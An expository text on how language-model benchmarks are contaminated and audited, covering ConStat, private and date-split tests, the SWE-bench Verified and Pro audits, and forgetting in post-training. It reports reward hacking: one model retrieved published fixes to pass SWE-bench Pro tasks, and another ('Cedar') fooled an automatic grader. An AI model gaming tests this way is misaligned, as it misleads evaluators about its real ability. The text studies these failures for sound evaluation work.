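A sample-specific comparison would expose Ash, which had memorized questions from the household finance benchmark, but detecting Birch requires the benchmark-specific comparison. Cedar had learned to satisfy the automatic grader, so it would pass both comparisons if they used that grader.

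To test ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained models on benchmark questions. ConStat detected 98% of the cases of sample-specific contamination, while the best existing method detected 71%, even with its threshold tuned on questions known to be clean. For syntax-specific contamination, the figures were 89% and 85%. All the contamination happened during fine-tuning, when it affects scores more than it would early in pretraining. ConStat also flagged several popular models of the time, including Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and the three models at the top of a public leaderboard.

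ConStat's estimate is relative to the reference models. If most of them have inflated scores on GSM8K, ConStat will miss a suspect model whose score is inflated by the same amount. It can also flag a model whose scores on two tests differ for a legitimate reason. For example, a model trained mainly on science texts may do better on one science test than another because the first covers more of what it learned. For this reason, Dekoninck and colleagues treat benchmark-specific contamination as the mildest type and advise more care in interpreting it.

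### Questions written after training

A question written after a model's training data was collected can't have been in that data, so evaluators can check dates instead of searching the data. Splitting Codeforces problems by date to test GPT-4 was an early example. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and LiveBench, which covers several skills, apply this method by regularly adding recent questions.

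Later questions may also be harder. Comparing two models with different training cutoffs can separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having trained on the questions. Suppose an older model's data ends in January and a newer model's ends in July. Both are tested on problems from a spring contest, which only the newer model could have trained on, and from an autumn contest, which neither could have.

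| Model | Spring contest | Autumn contest |
|---|---|---|
| Older (data ends in January) | 60% | 50% |
| Newer (data ends in July) | 75% | 58% |

The newer model's score falls by 17 points, but the older model's also falls by 10, and memorization can't explain the older model's drop. The 7-point difference is an estimate of how much the newer model gained from exposure to the spring problems. This assumes that the newer model's true advantage over the older one is the same on both contests. A precise estimate also takes a lot of problems, because it combines the noise of four scores. With 100 problems in each contest, the standard error could be nearly 10 points.

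Questions chosen for their recent date are useful only for a short time, because next year's models may train on them. Recent questions also aren't always original, because examiners reuse ideas and sometimes whole problems. And a single published cutoff may not cover all of a model's training data. For example, a model released in autumn may have finished pretraining in winter but gone through post-training in summer.

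### Private tests and saturation

Keeping questions secret avoids the dependence on dates. GPT-4's nearly equal scores on public and private HellaSwag questions were reassuring for this reason, and SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, also keeps some of its tasks private. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares 25 leaderboard entries on public and held-out tasks. The scores differed by 2.7 points on average. The two sets of tasks put about 280 of the 300 pairs of entries in the same order, which gives a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders) of 0.87. These results show little sign of overfitting to the public tasks, but the benchmark is new, so a leak would have had little time to affect the scores.

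A private test can still leak, because evaluating a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on such data, but they held back a few extra GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked this way. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions.

Private tests don't seem to stay useful for longer than public ones, according to Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 text benchmarks presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its apparent ceiling and too close together to tell apart. They measure this with an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models, $s_1-s_5$, with its standard error:

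$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\right)^2\right].$$

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and public and private tests had similar index values.

This result doesn't show that private tests fail to prevent leaks. Models can all score near the top of a test because they have memorized it or because they have learned the skill, and the index can't distinguish between the two. Hiding the questions should prevent only memorization, so a private test may be saturated because good models have learned the skill.

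The evidence is also weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that public benchmarks saturate faster because they found no difference, but four private benchmarks are too few to rule out even a large one. Their narrower advice, not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful, is easier to defend.

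The index also depends heavily on how it treats a benchmark's size. Akhtar and colleagues calculated standard errors as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions, so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose the first and fifth models score 95% and 92% on a test of 1,319 questions. The study's formula treats these as about 36 questions and gives an index of 0.76, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the index is almost zero, because a 3-point gap on that many questions is clearly real. When the researchers switched to the ordinary standard error, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less secure than the comparisons between them.

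### Humanity's First Exam

Altered questions can also show how consistently a model uses an ability it has. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 136 families of four closely related questions. The questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that four answers drawn from each question's six are all correct:

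$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$. If a model gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its score for the family is 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%. The scores fall mostly because the strict measure requires 16 correct answers in a row. If errors were spread at random, a model with 97% single-try accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models do better than that because their errors are concentrated in a few questions.

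The fall isn't evidence of overfitting, and Kelly and colleagues don't claim it is. They wrote new questions for the exam and kept 432 of the 544 private, so the models had no familiar version to do better on. The 12 best models' scores on the first question written for each family were within 4.5 points of their scores on that question's variants.

The exam provides a useful baseline for tests of memorization that use altered questions. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. Because models often fail one of several similar questions even when all of them are new, a single failure on a slightly changed riddle is weak evidence that a model memorized the original, though people often take it as proof.

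About 8% of the wrong answers look like overfitting, because the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. This figure is approximate, because a language model classified the errors and people only spot-checked its labels. Mistakes in reading images were far more common, at 73%.

The scores are weaker evidence of everyday reliability. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it while they were developing the exam. This makes the set harder than a random sample of easy questions, although most of the models they later ranked came out after that selection. People answered 90.8% of the first questions correctly on one try, and nobody measured how often a person could get 16 in a row.

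### Giving every model the same practice

New questions in the old style can't detect overfitting to a type of test. To address this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same practice questions before testing it. For MMLU, they trained each of their 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Training made three passes through each set. The older models improved a lot, some from the level of random guessing, while the newer ones gained little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar material.

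They tested the remedy by creating the problem on purpose. They trained a copy of each older model on the practice material, which gave the copies an advantage about as large as the one newer models had. They then trained both the originals and the copies on the practice material, and the advantage disappeared. So the method can remove an advantage known to come from practice. However, it requires extra computing and needs suitable practice questions, which many tests lack.

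The choice of practice questions also affects test scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave the same model 1,000 practice examples from different sources, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the test itself. The model first practises on one question with a known answer. It then answers each remaining test question many times without access to the correct answer, and the algorithm rewards the most common answer.

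They tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on versions of it that other teams had trained further in reasoning. According to those teams' published scores, the further training had added an average of 27 points. Once every model had the same preparation, the difference almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, was an exception and kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

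The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The preparation is itself reinforcement learning, so the base model may have caught up by learning some of the same skills the other models learned earlier. MATH-500 is also a poor test for Qwen2.5-Math because the model could complete over half of the test's questions word for word. Rewarding the most common answer may have made it better at recalling leaked solutions. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half the test and scoring the other half, with almost equal results, but that check doesn't help if both halves leaked during pretraining. They found a similar pattern in Llama models, where a leak is a less likely explanation.

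Equal preparation measures what a model could do with some practice, which is useful to someone planning to train it further. Someone who will use the model as released may care more about the ordinary score, because a model that already knows how to handle a type of question helps them more than one that could learn to.

### Rankings and scores

Inflated scores matter less if a benchmark is used to find the better model. A leak that adds five points to every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Hardt argues that rankings, rather than scores, are the main thing machine learning benchmarks have reliably produced. His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Researchers retrained the important models from the era of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, on a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot. Accuracy scores generally don't carry over between datasets, but the models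 ranked in the same order.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes this as the difference between using a score as a compass, to rank models, and using it as a certificate, to establish how capable a model is. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs only the correct ranking. For a hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use, an inflated score is a serious problem even if the ranking is right.

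Hardt is more cautious about language models. Some have had more training than others for a given type of test, so a worse model can score higher than a better one. Many benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models. According to an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

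His own group measured how much of the disagreement comes from unequal practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after giving them identical training for each benchmark. Before this training, the average τ between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, as Zhang (2026) reports in a blog post, so two benchmarks ranked roughly a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. After it, the average τ rose to 0.76, according to a summary by Paper Notes, which reduces that share to about one pair in eight. Benchmarks can therefore rank language models fairly consistently, but only after identical training, which most leaderboards don't provide. Even then, a saturated test can't rank the best models, because the differences between them are smaller than the noise.

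### Problems nobody has solved

A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem if no solution has been published. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, which human mathematicians had proved only up to dimension three. The models presumably used techniques from earlier papers, but they had to combine them into an argument that was not in any training set. The Lean check also rules out Cedar's kind of failure, in which a persuasive wrong answer fools the grader.

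Results like this are the strongest evidence that a model's ability goes beyond recall, but they cover only a narrow range of abilities. When people and a model work together, it can be hard to tell which supplied the key idea. One success doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve, so it gives no success rate. It also doesn't show how much a leak raised the same model's score on an ordinary benchmark. Collecting many open problems into one test would partly solve this, and Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* discusses one such test, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each problem is useful only until someone publishes a solution and later models train on it.

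Once the solution to a problem has been published, researchers can no longer use that problem to distinguish ability from recall. Suppose researchers ask a model to devise a training method as good as one that people have developed but not yet published. The model achieves 20% of the human method's improvement. A year later, after the method has been published, a newer model achieves 60%. The newer model may be a better researcher, or it may have recalled parts of the published method. To find out which, the researchers would have to test it against another method that is still unpublished.

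## The SWE-bench Verified audit of 2026

OpenAI released the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon adopted it as a standard measure of programming ability. Every task comes from a bug report or feature request that programmers have already resolved in public, so a model may have trained on the answer. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many of the hardest tasks had tests that rejected correct answers, and because leading models could recite some of the published fixes (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

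### Tests that reject correct fixes

The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. The model receives a report of a problem and the project's code from before the problem was fixed, and it edits the code. Hidden tests grade the edit. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. Others pass on the old code and check that the edit hasn't broken anything. The edited code has to pass them all.

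The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that also works may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* already listed overly specific tests among the faults of the original SWE-bench from 2023. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

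In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only a particular implementation. One task was to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour the task description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

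The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests are one reason a model struggles. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If the rest are sound and no model can pass a flawed one, the highest possible score is 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% record. The audit would also have missed most tasks with tests so weak that wrong fixes pass, because o3 would usually have passed those.

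### Questioning models about the fixes

OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1.

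OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. This method needs only text output, so it works on competitors' models that don't provide token probabilities.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the original fix and the tests.
2. It questioned the target model for up to 15 turns. It could vary its prompts and write the opening words of the target's reply.
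3. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new information about the task the reply contained, and GPT-5 could change its approach.
4. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the published examples by hand.

All three models reproduced fixes or task text for some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task, Gemini wrote the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. The other two published examples are less clear-cut. GPT-5.2 had a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. A programmer could guess most of the fix from that, but GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix deleted that passage, so Claude may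 have memorized an older version of Astropy without training on the fix.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite, and even that number wouldn't show how much recall raised the scores. GPT-5 was given the answer and had 15 turns to get the model to recite it. A model taking the test gets only the report and the code, so it might not recall a fix that it would recite under questioning.

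### Why flawed tests make a leak worse

Leaked answers add little to a strong model's score on fair tasks, because the model would solve most of them anyway. But if the tests require a function name that the task never mentions, a model that hasn't seen the fix would almost always fail, so a leak can raise the score on such tasks by nearly 100 percentage points.

Suppose two equally skilled models take a 500-task benchmark on which 80 tasks require a detail that the task description omits. Each model solves 378 of the other 420. The first was not trained on any of the fixes and passes 4 of the 80 by chance, for a total score of 76.4%. The second was trained on the fixes for half of the 80. It passes 36 of those 40 and 2 of the others, and scores 83.2%. The 6.8-point difference comes entirely from training on the fixes, and it is larger than the six-month rise in the record score that prompted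 OpenAI's audit.

If GPT-5.2 relied on memory for all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks it solved, that recall added 6.2 points to its score. Some of those solutions may have been good guesses, since the surrounding code can suggest a name like `get_annotation`. OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of them. Recall may also have helped on the sound tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. That is plausible for scores near the ceiling, where many of the remaining tasks are flawed, but the audit didn't measure how much exposure raised scores.

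### Independent tests of recall

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) had already found signs of recall. Models were given an issue report and the project's name, without any code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The paper reports accuracy of at most 53% on tasks from other popular Python projects. Models also did worse on newer issue reports from the SWE-bench Verified projects, which general familiarity with those projects can't easily explain.

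*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could name every file that a fix had changed. The model succeeded on 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on only 12% to 17% of tasks in three comparison sets. This test is harder when a fix changes more files, which may exaggerate the gap. When one correct file was enough, the model succeeded on 73% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 34% to 43% of tasks in the comparison sets. With a list of the project's files in the prompt, the figures were 84% and 69% to 87%. Much of the advantage therefore disappeared once the model no longer had to recall the file names.

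Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect on scores by disguising the projects. They changed names throughout the code (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`) and reordered and rewrote some passages, without changing what the programs did. They also reworded the reports. Scores fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 14.4 points lower, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

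Disguised code might simply be harder to work with, so they also disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models. The model's score stayed at 17.3%, but this is weak evidence that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder. The model had solved only 19 of the tasks, so a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which is within the noise. The number of steps it took is better evidence. The disguise added 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks, so most of the extra work seems to come from losing familiar names.

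However, the falls of 6 to 14 points reflect some real knowledge of the projects as well as recall of the fixes. A programmer who knows Django well would also be slower in a copy with all the names changed, and that knowledge is useful to anyone who works on Django.

Models from different developers also differ widely in how much code they recite from memory. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models built whole programs whose originals were public. The highest share of 12-token sequences matching the original in any one program was 98% for Claude Fable 5 and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recall could therefore distort the ranking of models as well as their scores.

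### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a set of 1,865 larger tasks from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent both leaks and unfair tests. They took public code only from projects with copyleft licences, whose terms discourage companies from training on it, and they bought private code from startups. They also listed the requirements for each task and any function names the tests depended on. They released 731 of the tasks and kept the rest private.

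Early scores on SWE-bench Pro were much lower than on SWE-bench Verified. Deng and colleagues reported at most 43.6% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the startups' code, though the startups' code may have been harder. When OpenAI repeated its questioning on SWE-bench Pro, leaks were rarer and less serious, and no model recited a complete fix. This suggests that the questioning does not by itself cause models to recite fixes.

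SWE-bench Pro's tests turned out to have faults similar to those in the old tests. In May 2026, Datacurve reported that the benchmark's automatic graders had given the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, but OpenAI's own audit in July also found widespread faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

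By then, the leading models' score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, even if it solved every sound task. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check too little. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in one OpenAI review and 9.4% in the other. Models may also have guessed or remembered unstated details, or found the fixes online during the test.

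Models can also inflate their scores without memorization by looking up the fix. Jain reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, or about 55% of all tasks. When Jain's team at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This 14-point drop implies that the model could solve most of the tasks where it had retrieved the fix without looking it up, though perhaps partly from memory.

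Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the public tasks, discarded 89 and blocked internet access during the test. Where a test checked behaviour that the instructions didn't mention, they added that behaviour to the instructions without describing the original solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then had to solve the task from the revised text. On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. Faulty tasks therefore probably caused many of the earlier failures, although the models had also improved. Blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so these scores may still partly reflect recall.

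### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. Alongside the scores, publishers would report what reviewers found, which unstated details the tests require, and how they checked for leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would also report a separate score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

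According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the suspect problems out of its headline scores. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish the task-by-task labels from either of its audits. With the labels for SWE-bench Verified, outsiders could compare a model's results on the 82 flawed tasks with its results on the others. If a model did much better on the flawed tasks than equally capable models, there would be strong reason to suspect recall. Outsiders could also check the reviewers' judgement, which matters because OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks.

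Publishing the unstated details is risky because later models may train on them and pass the flawed tests for that reason. Publishing only the IDs of the flawed tasks would avoid most of that risk and still let outsiders calculate the second score.

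## Measuring what post-training makes a model forget

GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed during RLHF, but an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Early research on what models lose in post-training used total scores and produced conflicting results. Later work compares a model's answers to the same questions before and after training, and also checks for changes in behaviour that knowledge tests don't measure.

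### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is ability that a model loses as a side effect of training it to behave as wanted. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for one without using reinforcement learning. They put 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant in front of each test question, and compared scores with and without the conversations. On two Python programming tests, the conversations made small models significantly worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, scores fell slightly at every model size. Changing the format of the LAMBADA questions affected scores much more than adding the conversations did.

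A prompt is a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might harm a model's abilities more. OpenAI found such harm when it developed InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that the RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. People still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to their own requests in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3.

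The models that lost ability had been trained with a KL penalty, which is supposed to stop a model from moving too far from its starting point. There are two likely reasons it didn't prevent the losses. First, the penalty measures changes only in answers to the reinforcement learning prompts, which were customers' requests, mostly in English, so it gives little protection to abilities those requests rarely use. Second, the reference model was the one produced by SFT, so the penalty couldn't restore anything GPT-3 had lost during SFT.

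Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep training on some of the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The model then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. The second part is the average log-probability the model gives to passages $z$ from the pretraining data, weighted by $\gamma$. If training on customers' requests makes the model worse at predicting French text, the second part falls, which pushes the parameters back towards values that predict French text well.

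This greatly reduced the losses and hardly changed how much people liked the answers. But it requires the pretraining data, which is usually unavailable to anyone adapting another company's model.

### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for a remedy for forgetting that works without the pretraining data. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on chat conversations using SFT. For most experiments they then used rejection sampling, a simple relative of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on the chosen answers before writing new ones.

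As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Across the training methods that Lin and colleagues plotted, translation scores varied by more than 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation, but common-sense accuracy varied by less than 2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues compared each model with its version after SFT, so the tax they measured excludes anything lost during SFT, while Ouyang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-3 includes it.

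The remedy that worked best was to average the parameters from before and after this training:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the parameters before and after training, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a parameter changed from 0.40 to 0.50 and $\alpha$ is 0.7, the averaged model uses 0.47. Developers do the averaging after training, so they can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining the model.

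Averaging lowered the reward somewhat, as did every other method the researchers tried. But for a given reward, it generally preserved more of the model's other abilities than stopping training early, penalizing changes to the parameters, or using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of added parameters. It also beat mixing in pretraining data on two of the three groups of tests, even when the mix contained four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The researchers suggest mixing did worse because the added text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining corpus.

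Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the test scores. Lin and colleagues think these layers handle basic features of words that every task needs, so they developed a version of averaging with a different $\alpha$ for each part of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 also preferred the model's answers to a standard set more often, 9.3% of the time instead of 8.1%. The gains are small, and it isn't clear from these figures how much of the original loss they recovered.

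### The case for a negative tax

Lin and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA on preference data that Anthropic had collected for a study with the opposite result. That study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), reports that RLHF improved performance on almost all the language tests and was fully compatible with training for special skills such as Python programming.

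People later called this kind of gain a negative alignment tax. The argument is that a base model has often learned the answer to a question but doesn't give it, because it continues the text instead of answering. Training it to follow requests should then raise its score on almost any test, which would also give developers a commercial reason to do the training.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since the sample conversations in Askell and colleagues' experiment made small models worse at programming and large models better. The choice of tests also affects the result. If training improves a model's mathematics but weakens its French, a developer who tests mostly mathematics will find a negative tax (a net gain), while one who tests mostly translation will find a positive tax. Both totals combine gains with losses, so neither shows which abilities got worse.

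### Counting the answers that change

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that total scores are especially misleading for knowledge. A model that learns the name of one US president hasn't made up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that change from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, is the share that change from wrong to right:

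$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{\mathrm{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\mathrm{post}}=0\big],\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{\mathrm{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\mathrm{post}}=1\big].$$

$N$ is the number of questions, and $a_i$ is 1 if the model gets question $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. The total score changes by $BT-F$, so large losses can be hidden by equally large gains. For example, when Meta turned the Llama 3.1 8B base model into an assistant, the model forgot the answers to 10.8% of the questions and gained the answers to 11.4%, after an adjustment for guessing, so its total score rose by less than a point.

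The adjustment is necessary because most of the tests are multiple choice. A model may guess a question right before training and wrong afterwards without having lost any knowledge. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then about one lucky one, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ gets $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of the questions right by luck. They estimate the share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance as

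$$F_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\mathrm{post}}\big),$$

and the adjusted figure is

$$F_{\mathrm{true}}=\max\big(F-F_{\mathrm{chance}},\,0\big).$$

The chance figure for backward transfer comes out the same, because swapping the accuracies before and after training doesn't change the product.

Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and it gains no new right answers. It has lost 100 right answers, so the raw forgetting is 10%. The 200 wrong answers before training imply about 67 lucky guesses. After training, the model gets 30% of questions wrong, and 30% of 67 is 20. Chance therefore accounts for 2%, and the adjusted forgetting is 8%. Both the 2025 preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 give "about 6%" for this example, which doesn't match their formula.

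The formula is approximate because it assumes that the model is as likely to be right on a question it guessed before as on any other question. But the model often has to guess the same questions again after training, and each guess has a 75% chance of being wrong. Consider a model that knows 733 of the 1,000 answers and guesses the other 267, both before and after training. It gets about 67 of its guesses right each time. If it guesses afresh, about 50 of those 67 will turn wrong, and the formula subtracts only 13 of them. The adjusted forgetting would be 3.7%, even though the model had forgotten nothing.

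The method can also miss real losses, because a model that forgets an answer will still guess it right a quarter of the time. In the example where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, Harmon and colleagues' own estimate of what the model knows falls from 73.3% of the answers to 60%. That is a loss of 13.3 points, while the adjusted forgetting is 8 points.

There is some evidence that the noise is smaller in practice than fresh guessing would imply. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, forgot 1.3% of the answers and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training barely changed the model, in which case these figures are mostly noise. Weaker models guess more often, so their figures may contain more noise. When the researchers counted only changes that appeared in two separate runs of the test, the results closely tracked the adjusted figures. The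 method is therefore better for comparing how much models forget than for counting the facts any one model has lost.

### What almost 30 models forgot

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of a model and a type of further training. They used 12 benchmarks according to the main text, though the appendix lists 18, and the benchmarks together cover nearly 100 subjects. They ran each model on the tests at least three times, and gave base models a few worked examples so that the answers would be in the right format.

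The table shows some of the results, all as shares of the full set of questions. "Known before" is the estimated share of questions whose answers the model knew before the training, excluding lucky guesses.

| Model after training | Type of training | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | More pretraining, on code | 60.4% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base model to assistant | 54.5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
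| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Base model to assistant | 72.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Base model to reasoning model | 72.3% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Base model to reasoning model | 54.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| LIMO v1 32B | A little reasoning data | 74.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | A lot of coding data | 62.4% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 8B | A lot of mathematics data | 54.5% | 28.8% | 4.2% |

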